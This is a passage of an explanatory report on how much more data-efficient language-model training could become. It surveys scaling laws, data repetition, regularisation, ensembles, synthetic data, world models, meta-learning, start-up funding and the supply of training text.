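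The multiplier for a compute-optimal model is also more reliable than the one for the 8-billion-parameter model. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) fitted the same law to their own models and got quite different exponents, a = 0.283 and b = 0.435. Their constants again give about 8.5 for a compute-optimal model, but about 270 instead of 55 for the 8-billion-parameter model. They trained no model larger than 600 million parameters, so the 270 is an unreliable extrapolation, but it shows how much the larger model's multiplier depends on the fit.

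### Where the formula may break

The law assumes that the model sees each token once and that size and data affect the loss independently. If the effects are independent, increasing the dataset from 100 million to 400 million tokens should lower the loss by the same amount at every model size. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* by training models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters for many passes over small datasets. The benefit of more data grew with model size. Scarce data therefore hurt large models more than the law predicts, and if the same is true at larger scales, an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed by less than a factor of 8.5.

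The constants also describe only one family of models, trained in one way. Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve, which follows if only size changes, but this doesn't rule out better training moving language models to another curve. The formula predicts average loss on text like the training text, whereas the most important human advantage is in learning new skills, and nobody knows how to convert between the two.

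### Reading the same text again

A developer who has run out of new text can train on the same text again. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes (epochs) over a dataset were nearly as good as training on the same amount of fresh text. After that, the value of further passes fell quickly.

The first few passes over a dataset help because a model doesn't learn everything useful in one pass. *q0* trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, and its loss was 3.802 after one pass and 3.365 after four. But once a model has learned the patterns that the text shares with other text, further passes mostly teach it particular names, phrases and typos.

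Qin and colleagues measured how much extra passes are worth in fresh text. In their formula, r extra passes over a dataset are worth

R × (1 − e^(−r/R))

fresh datasets of the same size. For small r this is close to r, so the first repeats count almost fully. For large r it approaches R, which is the most that repetition can ever add.

Muennighoff and colleagues had used the same formula with a fixed R of about 15, which makes three extra passes worth 2.7 fresh datasets. Qin and colleagues found that R falls as model size and data per parameter increase. At 20 tokens per parameter, roughly what Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, the Qin fit gives an R of about 19 for a 14-million-parameter model but only 4 for a 600-million-parameter one. For the larger model, three extra passes are worth about 2.1 fresh datasets.

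When Qin and colleagues extrapolated to larger models, the 2023 rule that data can be repeated for up to four passes held only at around 3 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. Beyond that, they recommend fewer passes. The leading models are far larger, so repeating data may help them less than the 2023 result suggests.

Under both versions of the formula, repetition never makes a model worse, but Kim and colleagues found that it eventually does. They point out that, before fitting their law, Muennighoff and colleagues had removed most of the runs in which this happened. Preventing that decline was the first step in Kim and colleagues' method.

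### Unlimited compute, step by step

*Pre-training under infinite compute*, the paper behind the 5.17-fold gain, starts with a standard recipe for training on 200 million tokens of web text, and tunes the model size and the number of passes over the data. Larger models soon stopped helping, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

Kim and colleagues first strengthened regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting the details of its training data. They used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. A weight stays large only if the training data repeatedly reinforce it, so patterns that appear often survive better than the details of one passage. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this stronger weight decay, larger models always did better, and the loss followed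 the curve 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43, with N in billions of parameters. On this curve, an infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43.

The second change was to train several models separately and average their predictions, a method called ensembling. The models start from different random weights and are trained on the text in a different order, so they learn somewhat different patterns and make different mistakes. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the predicted limit for a single model of any size. Models in a large ensemble should also be trained with more passes over the data and weaker weight decay than a model used alone. Each one then memorises more, but averaging removes many of the resulting errors.

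Finally, Kim and colleagues compressed an ensemble by distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. They generated new text with eight models, then trained a single model, the size of one of the eight, on both that text and the original. The distilled model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over one model and took an eighth as much compute to run. Surprisingly, a model also improved when its only teacher was a single model of its own size.

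| Recipe, with 200 million tokens of text | Held-out loss | Data-efficiency multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 3.75 | 1 |
| One 300-million-parameter model, strong weight decay | 3.57 | |
| One infinitely large model, strong weight decay (predicted) | 3.43 | 2.29 |
| One 300-million-parameter model, distilled from eight | 3.36 | |
| Eight 300-million-parameter models | 3.32 | |
| Infinitely many 300-million-parameter models (predicted) | 3.27 | |
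| Infinitely many, infinitely large models (predicted) | 3.17 | 5.17 |

The best single model that Kim and colleagues trained had a multiplier of 2.09, and their best ensemble, of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, had 3.75. These measured figures are safer than the predicted limits. When the researchers repeated the work with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, the predicted gain stayed above fivefold.

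### The 17.5-fold gain in mathematics

Kim and colleagues also tried some of these methods on a pretrained model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. They trained it further on 4 billion tokens from a collection of mathematical text and compared it with a model trained on all 73 billion tokens in the collection.

| Further training on mathematical text | Average score on three mathematics tests |
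|---|---|
| None | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, original settings | 30.6% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches | 34.5% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches, several passes | 35.8% |
| The same, with four models averaged | 40.4% |
| The same, with eight models averaged | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, original settings | 39.2% |

The 17.5-fold gain comes from comparing the last two rows. This is a real saving for someone who has only 4 billion tokens, but the comparison favours the new method because the run with 73 billion tokens used a single model and the original settings, even though smaller batches (fewer examples per adjustment of the weights) had improved the score by almost 4 points on the small dataset. No single model trained on 4 billion tokens matched the 73-billion-token run. The abstract of Kim and colleagues' paper for the ICLR 2026 conference keeps the 5.17-fold figure but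 drops the 17.5-fold one.

### Hiding words from the model

In June 2026, Xu and colleagues added a second kind of regularisation. At each step, the model predicts the next token twice, once from the original text and once from a copy with random tokens hidden. The model can't rely on recognising a passage when parts of it are missing, so it has to rely more on general patterns.

Xu and colleagues got the idea from diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden tokens. Earlier studies had found that these models learn more from small datasets than ordinary language models do. Xu and colleagues found the same when they trained on 100 million tokens with the usual weight decay, with a loss of 3.60 for a diffusion model and 3.88 for an ordinary one. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss fell to 3.48 and the ordinary model's to 3.42. The diffusion model's figure is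 only an upper bound on its true loss, so the two were about equal. Most of the diffusion model's apparent advantage had come from comparing it with a poorly regularised ordinary model.

Hiding tokens still helped a little when the ordinary model used for comparison had strong weight decay. At 1.4 billion parameters, it lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317, and the loss fell at every model size and with all five random seeds. Xu and colleagues estimate that this is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much data. That multiplier is more convincing than many larger ones because the baseline was strong. The largest model also improved on six of eight measures of ability, including a gain of 10.2 percentage points on a set of yes-or-no questions.

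### Making more text from the same corpus

A model can also train on paraphrases of a text. In July 2026, Qin and colleagues compared this with repeating the original. They had a small language model rewrite each document up to 16 times, for example as a list of questions and answers or as a table. With 20 tokens per parameter, paraphrasing was better for models below about 50 million parameters, but repetition was better above about 190 million. They extrapolated that paraphrasing would not help models with 7 billion parameters or more.

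This may be due more to the paraphrases than to synthetic text in general. The model that wrote them had only 1.7 billion parameters, and rewriting a document as a table adds little that a large model couldn't get from the original.

Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to find something that ordinary training misses. Two news stories about the same flood, or a textbook chapter and a forum question about it, share ideas that neither spells out. Ordinary pretraining mostly treats them as unrelated documents. The new method has three steps:

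1. Find pairs of documents in the corpus with similar meanings.
2. Train a model to write the second document of a pair when given the first.
3. Use that model to write new documents from the whole corpus, and mix them into the pretraining data.

The model that writes the new text learned how from the same corpus, so the text doesn't add a stronger model's knowledge, although a separate model did find the similar pairs. Yang and colleagues trained models of 3 and 6 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens, including repeated or synthetic ones. Training on 20 times as much real text improved question answering over plain repetition, and the method achieved up to about 60% of that improvement.

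If scores rise with the logarithm of the amount of data, getting 60% of that improvement from real text would take about six times as much of it. This estimate is rough and uses the best result, but the experiment is valuable because it used thousands of times more tokens than most work in this area. It also suggests that Qin and colleagues' poor forecast for paraphrasing doesn't apply to all synthetic text.

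### Learning from patterns before language

Another proposal is to teach a model useful skills before training it on language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once, each following a rule based on the state of its neighbours. In early 2026, Lee and colleagues generated many such grids, each with its own randomly chosen rule, and trained a model to predict how they would develop. The model has to work out the rule from the earlier steps, which resembles in-context learning. The researchers then trained it on language in the normal way.

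A model with 1.6 billion parameters that was first trained on 164 million tokens of these patterns had 5.7% lower perplexity on text than one trained without them. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss was about 0.06 lower. Training first on the patterns also seemed to help more than training first on ten times as many tokens of ordinary web text.

*Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, October 2026) reproduced a similar gain of 5.4%, but most of it disappeared when the random numbers that represent each token at the start of training were much smaller. Both models improved with this change, but the one trained without the patterns improved more.

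Stern and colleagues then tuned each method separately. Adding the patterns on top of normal training helped with 50 or 100 million tokens of natural text, but the advantage was gone by 1 billion. With a fixed compute budget and 100 million tokens of text, rereading the text gave a lower loss than using any of the artificial data they tried, including nested brackets. There was also no benefit in a larger test with 881 million parameters and 50 billion tokens.

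The first question matters more for data efficiency because it concerns what a learner can get from a fixed amount of text when compute is plentiful. The patterns seem to supply a useful prior at that small scale, but the models lost what they had learned from them once they began training on language. Mixing the patterns into the text throughout training prevented this loss but did not significantly improve the models' predictions of text.

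### The NanoGPT Slowrun

The NanoGPT Slowrun is an open contest to get the lowest held-out loss from 100 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. In March 2026, the organisers claimed a tenfold gain in data efficiency, saying that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had reached a loss that a standard model would normally need a billion tokens to reach (Q Labs, *NanoGPT Slowrun*, 2026).

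Slowrun's claim fits Kim and colleagues' results, since both use heavy regularisation, repetition and ensembles. Its multiplier is higher than their 5.17 partly because the baselines differ. Slowrun multipliers are relative to nanochat, an open-source training recipe, while Kim and colleagues compared their method with a standard recipe they had already tuned for repeated data.

A team from Q Labs and Princeton improved on the tenfold result in June with a method called q0. The team trained two models instead of eight, because each separate model has to learn the basics again, and saved many copies of both during training. They raised the learning rate every two passes, which pushed the model away from its current solution, and lowered it again before saving the next copy. Each copy also learned partly from the predictions of the copy before it. The team used a small set of held-out text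 to decide how much weight to give each copy's predictions.

With 256 passes in total, the older ensemble reached a multiplier of about 10 and the new method reached about 12. Increasing the new method's total to 960 passes, nearly four times as many, raised its multiplier to 12.9, a gain of less than 10%.

This gain requires much more computation. The ensemble processed 25.6 billion tokens, in 256 passes over 100 million, to learn about as much as a standard model would from 1 billion fresh tokens. The final *q0* run processed 96 billion. Making a prediction with its whole pool also requires running all 480 copies, although a selection of eight keeps much of the benefit.

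### BabyLM

BabyLM, a competition to train language models on roughly as many words as a child hears, has run every year since 2023. Its two main tracks limit training data to 10 million and 100 million words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). Teams can change the model's design and the way it trains, and most of the main tests concern grammar. Other tracks have let models learn from images or from conversation with a larger model. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track in English, Dutch and Chinese for this year's competition.

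The BabyLM Challenge's training data match childhood less closely than its name suggests. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that only 39% of the first year's text was language that children might plausibly encounter. The rest included sources such as Wikipedia.

The winners of the first competition used LTG-BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words. The organisers reported that it outperformed models trained on trillions of words. In the second year, the best entry combined filling in hidden words with predicting the next word, much as Xu and colleagues' method later did. The organisers also found that entries that used more training compute generally scored higher.

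BabyLM is good evidence that 100 million words are enough to learn most of a language's grammar, if a model trains on them intensively. It is much weaker evidence about everything else people learn from language. Picking the grammatical sentence from a pair doesn't require understanding either one, and the large models that BabyLM models beat were not designed or tuned for that kind of test.

### Do the gains multiply?

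Combining every method would save an enormous amount of data if their multipliers were all independent, and some of the gains do combine. Kim and colleagues found that ensembles multiplied the gain from regularisation by about 2.3, and that hiding tokens helped even after strong weight decay.

Other methods provide the same benefit in different ways. Strong weight decay removed the advantage of diffusion models, and better starting values removed most of the advantage of cellular automata. Multiplying the 8.5 from the Chinchilla formula by the 5.17 would also count the benefit of an infinitely large model twice. Most of these methods work by preventing memorisation, so each helps less when another is already in use.

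If the q0 multiplier of 12.9, the 1.3 from hiding tokens and the rough sixfold gain from synthetic bootstrapped pretraining were independent, together they would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 100. This is a generous upper estimate. Nobody has tested the combination, and the sixfold figure comes from a different kind of measurement, so the real combined gain is probably much lower.

### Would they work for the largest models?

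Kim and colleagues have some evidence that the gains would last on larger datasets. For each recipe, they fitted a curve showing how its best loss falls with more data. The curves had nearly the same exponent and levelled off at nearly the same loss. When two curves share both, the less efficient recipe needs a fixed multiple of the other's data to match its loss, however large the dataset. But each curve was fitted to four datasets, the largest with 1.6 billion tokens, so applying them to 15 trillion tokens means extrapolating more than 9,000-fold.

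Qin and colleagues, by contrast, found that extra passes over the data helped larger models less. The two findings are compatible, because Qin and colleagues measured how much a single model of fixed size can gain, while Kim and colleagues let the size and number of models grow without limit. A developer with a limited budget is closer to the situation Qin and colleagues studied.

Compute is the larger obstacle. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained had five models, each with seven parameters per training token and probably trained for about 16 passes over the data. Keeping those proportions with 15 trillion tokens would require five models of about 105 trillion parameters each. Training them would take roughly 20,000 times as much compute as one pass over that text with the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters. Even if pretraining compute keeps growing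 fourfold a year, the rate Kim and colleagues cite, an increase that large would take about seven years. A company could get part of the gain with far less compute, and may do so as fresh text runs out. It could also apply the methods only to scarce material, such as a field's technical literature, where the datasets are closer in size to those in the experiments.

Even the generous hundredfold saving would leave a large gap in language data. Today's open models train on about 75,000 to 400,000 times as many words as a person takes in by the age of 12 or by adulthood, so they would still need 750 to 4,000 times as many. With q0's measured 12.9-fold saving, they would need about 6,000 to 31,000 times as many. Patel's much higher estimate of human data, which includes all the senses, would narrow the gap. At the most favourable end of that estimate, a hundredfold saving would nearly close it.

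The Slowrun models train on 100 million tokens, which is close to the number of words a twelve-year-old has heard. After 960 passes over this data, the best ensemble answered only 49% of the questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test drawn from school science exams on which guessing would score about 25%.

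## What other ways of learning might close the gap?

Some researchers want to change how models learn instead of getting more out of each token in pretraining. Practice inside learned simulators has the best experimental support, but most of the evidence comes from video games. Brain-like reward functions and enormous models trained on tiny datasets are still mostly theoretical. Training models to learn quickly and store what they learn in their weights already works on a small scale. None of these methods has yet produced a language model that learns from about as little text as a person does.

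### Practising inside a learned simulator

A world model is a learned simulator of an environment. It predicts what will happen if an agent, such as a robot or game player, takes a certain action. The agent can use these predictions to compare several actions before choosing one, or it can train on whole episodes played out in the simulator. Both uses turn a small amount of real experience into a lot of practice.

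Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, describe a successor to the Atari-playing system EfficientZero. It works like this:

1. One neural network reduces the screen to a compact description of the situation.
2. Another predicts how that description will change after a given action, and what reward will follow.
3. The system samples some actions, imagines where they lead and spends most of its search on the promising ones.
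4. It plays the best action it found, then trains itself to favour that action in similar situations.
5. As its simulator improves, it goes back over old experience and revises its estimates of how good each situation was.

To estimate the value of a situation, the system adds up the rewards it imagines over the next few steps, plus a learned guess, V, about everything after that. For three imagined steps, the estimate is

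r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³V

where γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. Because V covers the distant future, the system only has to imagine a short way ahead.

The system played each of 26 Atari games for about two hours. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, its average score was 2.43 and its median was 1.29. But it beat the human score on only 15 games, and a few very high scores pulled up the average.

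| Game | Human score | EfficientZero V2's score | Result on the 0-to-1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demon Attack | 1,971 | 22,774 | 12.4 |
| Asterix | 8,503 | 61,810 | 7.4 |
| Seaquest | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 100 | 0.001 |

The human score was higher than every AI system's in the comparison on nine games, including Seaquest and Private Eye. Many of these games have rewards that are rare or take careful exploration to find, and a simulator does little to help a system predict a reward unlike any it has come across. A system can also do well on the other games without a simulator. BBF, which learns without one, had an average of 2.25 and a median of 0.92.

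### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft is a harder test. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to get a diamond. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), a system called DreamerV3 was the first to find diamonds without human examples or a planned series of easier tasks, and every copy found one within 100 million steps of play. Larger versions needed less data.

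Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, wanted a system to learn the task without touching the real game at all, as a robot might have to if trial and error were dangerous. They trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recorded play in three phases:

1. It learned to predict the next frames of video from the earlier ones and the player's actions.
2. It learned to imitate the players on 20 tasks, and to predict when a task would earn a reward.
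3. Starting from scenes in the recordings, it played on inside its own simulator and learned to prefer actions that led to predicted rewards.

Hafner and colleagues then tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 real games of an hour each. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and got a diamond in 0.7%. Imagined practice helped most with the hardest steps. A version of Google's Gemma 3, a model pretrained on text and images, made an iron pickaxe in only 11% of games after fine-tuning on the same recordings.

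Dreamer 4 did much better than VPT, an earlier OpenAI system trained on about 100 times as much video, but the simulator doesn't account for all of the difference. Plain imitation of the 2,541 hours of recordings also beat VPT. Those recordings included the players' true actions, while VPT learned from YouTube videos in which another model had guessed the actions. The 2,541 hours also amount to more than a year of full-time play, and Dreamer 4 still finds a diamond in only about one in 140 attempts.

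Hafner and colleagues also gave the agent a fixed sequence of intermediate tasks to follow. It would probably have struggled without one, because a diamond is usually many thousands of actions away. The agent's discount factor, γ, was 0.997, which reduces a reward 1,000 actions away to about 5% of its value.

The simulator needed few recorded actions, which is a more promising result for data efficiency. With all the video but only 100 hours of the players' actions, it gained 85% to 100% as much accuracy as it did with the full set of actions, depending on the measure. It could also predict the effects of actions fairly well in two regions of the game for which it had video but no recorded actions. Video without recorded actions is plentiful, so a future system might learn how the world behaves from video on the web and need only a little data about its own controls.

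### Would a simulator work outside games?

Small errors in a simulator add up. If each imagined step had a 99% chance of being right, all the steps in a 15-step sequence would be right 86% of the time, and in a 100-step sequence only 37%. Wang and colleagues therefore rely on real rewards early in training, before their simulator is accurate. They also suspect that DreamerV3's 15 imagined steps may be too many. Dreamer 4's simulator has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

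Byrnes has a different objection, which he first made about AlphaZero's games against itself. He argues that simulated practice still counts as practice. On its robot-control tasks, EfficientZero V2 simulates 32 states for each decision, so 100,000 real decisions come with at least 3.2 million simulated states. Asked whether the brain might run such simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time, Byrnes said he did not find that plausible. If he is right, world models could help developers use less real data without explaining how people learn from so little.

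The main difficulty for language models is that a simulator also needs data to learn from. In programming, a developer can run the code, which takes less computation and is more accurate than having a model predict the result. A simulator would be more valuable for negotiating a contract or running a hospital ward, but the records it would learn from are sparse. It would have to draw most of its knowledge from elsewhere, as Dreamer 4 did for the two regions its training covered only through video. Self-driving cars are a discouraging example, because Waymo and Tesla already train their software inside learned simulators and still use enormous amounts of driving data.

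### Rewards that evolution built in

The human genome is too small to hold a trained network, but it could hold instructions about what to learn from. Byrnes and the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone both think it does. In their view, large parts of the brain start with very little knowledge, and older parts with inborn circuits supply the reward and alarm signals that guide learning.

Suppose one of those circuits is a crude detector for small things that scuttle. It triggers alarm, and the rest of the brain learns to predict that alarm from whatever comes before it, such as the shape of a spider or somebody shouting "spider". Years later, the person jumps when told there is a spider on their back, even though genes don't encode English words. The brain has linked a simple inborn signal to a complicated, learned idea after very few examples.

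Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* argues that researchers have largely mastered two ingredients of modern AI, its architectures and its learning rules, but have explored very little of a third, the signals that training optimises. Pretraining uses one such signal, the error in predicting the next token. The essay proposes that evolution gave the brain many specific signals, which train different regions to learn what the animal needs. Marblestone likewise argued to Patel in December 2025 that the brain's advantage comes from its reward functions and not its architecture.

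The best evidence from machines is still the success of curiosity rewards in games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. It shows that one simple reward can make exploration far more productive, but not that a set of rewards would let a language model learn from a hundred-thousandth of the text. Byrnes himself doubts that rewards explain most of the gap in data efficiency. He puts more weight on the learning algorithm, which he thinks is a still-undiscovered kind of reinforcement learning that uses a world model.

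Gwern is sceptical of inborn knowledge in general. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, he writes that psychologists expected to trace many complicated social behaviours to genes and failed completely. He adds that some prey animals can run within hours of birth, while a human baby can't crawl for its first 5,000 hours. These are better arguments against inborn skills than against inborn rewards, since a baby born with few skills may need good rewards even more.

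Even if Marblestone is right, nobody has a full list of the brain's rewards. Many of them would suit a primate with a body but wouldn't help a model learn tax law. Developers would have to find useful equivalents by trial and error, which could take a lot of compute.

Other features of the brain have even less support as explanations. The brain probably doesn't use backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust each weight in a network. But Gwern notes that researchers have been proposing more brain-like learning rules since 1949, and these have performed worse than backpropagation or at best about as well. Sleep might matter too, since one theory holds that connections in the brain grow stronger during the day and weaken together at night. This would resemble weight decay, the method that helped Kim and colleagues' models avoid memorising.

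### Gwern's catapult

Gwern proposes training an enormous model on very little text, with a learning rate that repeatedly rises to a high level and falls again. He bases this on an effect called grokking. Researchers trained a small network on simple arithmetic, and it soon solved every training problem but almost none of the others. When they kept training for long enough, it sometimes began to solve the others too.

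His explanation is that the network first memorises the answers, which depends on large and precise weights. Weight decay and random disturbances keep disrupting that solution until the network reaches a simple, general rule. They are less likely to dislodge this rule because many different settings of the weights can express it. High learning rates would speed this up by throwing the model out of memorised solutions, hence the name "catapult", and low rates would let it settle into a better one.

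For language, Gwern imagines a model with about 100 trillion parameters, compared with perhaps a trillion for GPT-4. It would train on roughly 100 million words, chosen for variety and with repetition removed. He thinks the model has to be this large so that training can find a path from one solution to another without getting stuck.

The idea is appealing largely because it would explain some differences between people and language models. People have poor memories for text, forget nearly all of their early childhood and learn in spurts with many odd mistakes, but they generalise well. Language models can memorise whole pages and still make baffling errors. Gwern suggests that people have traded memory for abstraction, and he compares language models to savants, some of whom can recite whole books but struggle to explain a proverb. The theory started from these parallels, so they can't also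 confirm it.

The plan would take less compute than it might seem. A hundred million words is about 130 million tokens, so about 470 passes of the giant model over its small dataset would take as much compute as one pass of the largest Llama 3.1 model over 15 trillion tokens. Memory and time are harder problems. At two bytes each, 100 trillion parameters fill 200 terabytes, and because the training steps must run one after another, adding more chips would do little to speed them up.

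### How to test the catapult

Gwern suggests starting with small models and arithmetic, which language models often get right without learning a fully reliable method. A researcher would set aside the hardest 0.1% of problems, train models of several sizes with normal and catapult schedules, and measure how quickly errors on those problems fall as the models grow.

The rate at which errors fall as models grow matters more than any one model's score. If errors fall in proportion to 1/N^0.1, where N is the number of parameters, a model 100 times larger makes 37% fewer errors. With 1/N^0.2, it makes 60% fewer. A catapult method with the second curve would eventually make fewer errors than a method with the first, even if it made far more at small sizes. Researchers could then inspect the network to check whether it had learned a real procedure for addition.

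He also proposes a test with small image classifiers, which people can fool by making changes to an image that are too small for a human to notice. If the theory is right, a small network might become hard to fool just from long training on an unusual schedule. Few other theories predict this, so a clear success would be informative.

A failure would be less informative because Gwern expects catapulted models to look bad for most of their training. A supporter could blame a poor result on a bug, the wrong settings or stopping too soon. Gwern rates his proposal "unlikely" and says there is essentially no research on language models with more than 10 trillion parameters, or on cyclical learning rates for training large ones.

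The usual scaling formula, which Patel cites against relying on size alone, also gives little reason to hope that Gwern's method would work. Gwern answers that his method would follow a different formula, but he would still need to show this. The closest experiment so far may be q0, which, like Gwern's method, repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate. It produced no sudden jump in understanding, but its models were tens of thousands of times smaller than the one Gwern has in mind.

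### Learning to learn

Instead of hoping that fast learning will emerge from pretraining, developers can train for it directly. Researchers call this meta-learning. A well-known method from 2017, model-agnostic meta-learning, gives a model a few examples of a task and makes a small adjustment to its weights:

θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the starting weights, L for the model's error on the examples and α for the size of the adjustment. The method then tests the adjusted weights, θ′, on other examples of the same task and changes the starting weights so that the same small adjustment would have worked better. After many tasks, the model has starting weights that let it learn a lot about a new task from a few examples.

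Nottingham argues in *why don't we explicitly train models to be good at generalization?* that training models to generalise is the obvious way to reduce the amount of data reinforcement learning needs. Toby Ord points out that a right-or-wrong verdict after a 10,000-token attempt gives the model about one bit of information, while pretraining gives 3 to 16 bits per token. By that count, pretraining gives 30,000 to 160,000 times as much information per token. The comparison is a little unfair, since a verdict on the model's own attempt may be more useful than another word of web text. But if feedback is that scarce, it makes sense to train a model to learn as much as possible from each piece.

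In-context learning is the most successful example of learning to learn, though it arose mostly as a side effect of training models to predict the next token. Web text contains many small patterns, and a model that can pick up a new one from the preceding lines makes better predictions. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores may be another example, if developers did train their models on many similar games.

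Two results from 2025 apply the idea to changes in the weights. SEAL trains a model to write notes that it can learn from. Tandon and colleagues had a model adjust its weights as it read a text, and they used pretraining to find starting weights from which those adjustments help. The effect was similar to that of keeping the text in the prompt.

The main objection to meta-learning is that a model gets better at learning only the kinds of task it practised on. Nottingham accepts that it wouldn't prepare a model for something entirely unlike its training, but thinks it could cover most economically useful work. That is uncertain, because each update in the outer loop requires a whole episode of learning, and episodes are long for realistic jobs. Nottingham found little basic research on meta-learning at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and concluded that AI companies must be doing it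 privately, but the scarcity of such research at one conference is weak evidence of that.

Nottingham also suspects that Ilya Sutskever has meta-learning in mind. Sutskever told Patel that learner drivers improve quickly because they have a reliable inner sense of how well they are driving, and that it should be possible to build something similar. He declined to say how. His remark about drivers fits a theory of inborn rewards at least as well as it fits meta-learning. He added that human neurons may do more computation than people think, which would make the problem harder.

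### Keeping what was learned

For continual learning, a model also has to move what it learned from its prompt into its weights. SIEVE, which trained discount rules into a model's weights, is one of the stronger results so far, but it used one fixed set of rules. A deployed model would have to learn new material every day for years without losing the old.

The evidence on forgetting is mixed. SEAL's small model gradually forgot earlier passages, but Gwern argues that large pretrained models have so much spare capacity that severe forgetting hardly happens. Both could be right if forgetting lessens as models grow. Researchers could test this by teaching a much larger model hundreds of documents in turn and then questioning it on the first.

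Gwern also favours an old and little-used technique called dynamic evaluation, in which a model keeps training on its input as it works. It can make a small model perform like a larger one, or like one with more relevant material in its prompt. He suggests going further and training a model on a single hard problem, perhaps thousands of times, in the hope that it will find an approach it could not have found before. This training doesn't require the answer, because the model can train on the question and its own attempts. Test-time training on ARC-AGI puzzles is a modest version of the same idea, but each of those puzzles came with solved examples.

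### The companies betting on new methods

Investors have put large sums into companies that promise far better data efficiency. The best funded of the specialists is Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco company founded in late 2025 by the brothers Ben and Asher Spector and Aidan Smith. It raised its first $180 million in January 2026 and plans to try new loss functions and perhaps replace gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights used in nearly all training, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. In October, when it had no product on sale, the company raised another $1 billion at a valuation of $6 billion, four times its value in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*).

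Flapping Airplanes says people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models. That is close to the raw ratio of words in a training set to words in a childhood, so it is little help in estimating how much data a better method could save. The company has also been writing its own software for Nvidia's chips, and Asher Spector told Bloomberg that getting 10% more performance out of each chip would be very valuable. If that work succeeds, it could justify much of the investment in the company without any advance in learning from small datasets.

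Jerry Tworek, a former senior researcher at OpenAI, founded Core Automation to build models that learn continuously and need 100 times less data. The Decoder reported that he was seeking $500 million to $1 billion. He said he had left OpenAI because this kind of basic research was no longer a priority there. Even with a hundredfold saving, models would need far more words than a person does.

Adaption Labs is smaller and focuses on models that change as people use them. Its founders, Sara Hooker and Sudip Roy, previously worked at Google and the AI company Cohere, and announced $50 million in funding in February 2026. Hooker told Observer that users' feedback should change a model's behaviour immediately and that the company would explore learning without gradients, but she gave no measurements.

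Other new companies are pursuing related ideas. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs, which works on world models, raised about $1 billion in March 2026, and David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence to train systems through experience instead of existing data. Experienced researchers have persuaded investors to fund a search, but that is not evidence that anyone has found a method. Q Labs has published much more modest claims, with the dataset, the baseline and the size of the saving, so other researchers can check them.

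## What are the arguments for and against expecting it soon?

The strongest argument for expecting data-efficient generalisation soon is that AI systems may take over much of AI research and find the missing methods. The strongest argument against is that nobody has published a method that would achieve it just by being scaled up. Measured progress in AI has been very fast, but the measurements are mostly of savings in compute. Much of those savings may come from better training data, so the measurements are a poor guide to when models will learn well from small datasets.

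### The supply of text

One argument for expecting it soon starts from scarcity:

1. The compute that AI companies spend on training grows much faster than the stock of text worth training on.
2. When text runs short, extra compute is worth more to a company that can learn more from each page.
3. The companies have the money and the researchers to look for ways of doing so.

They will therefore try hard to save data, and with so much effort they will probably succeed before long.

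Training text is scarce. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for how often developers can usefully repeat it. They projected that language models would use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032 if trends at the time continued. A summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens for the stock.

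That interval is wide, but training sets have grown so fast that its width makes little difference to when the text would run out. In 2024, Epoch's director told the news site Semafor that the data used for training was growing by 200% a year and the data on the internet by about 7% (*Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*). If training data triples every year, as that rate implies, a developer who started with 40 trillion tokens would need 300 trillion in less than two years and 1,000 trillion in about three. But similar warnings have come too early before. The same article mentions a Stanford report that gave companies only months before they ran out, although Epoch had by then revised its estimate and expected the text to last another five or six years.

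The argument from data scarcity is weak where it assumes that companies that want a more data-efficient method will find one. They can also respond by making or buying new data. Forethought thinks that the shortage of good web text held back progress in 2025, but that reinforcement learning and other new techniques kept up the overall pace. A shortage of general text also gives companies a reason to get more out of pretraining, which is a different problem from learning one firm's software from its manual.

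### From a prototype to every leading model

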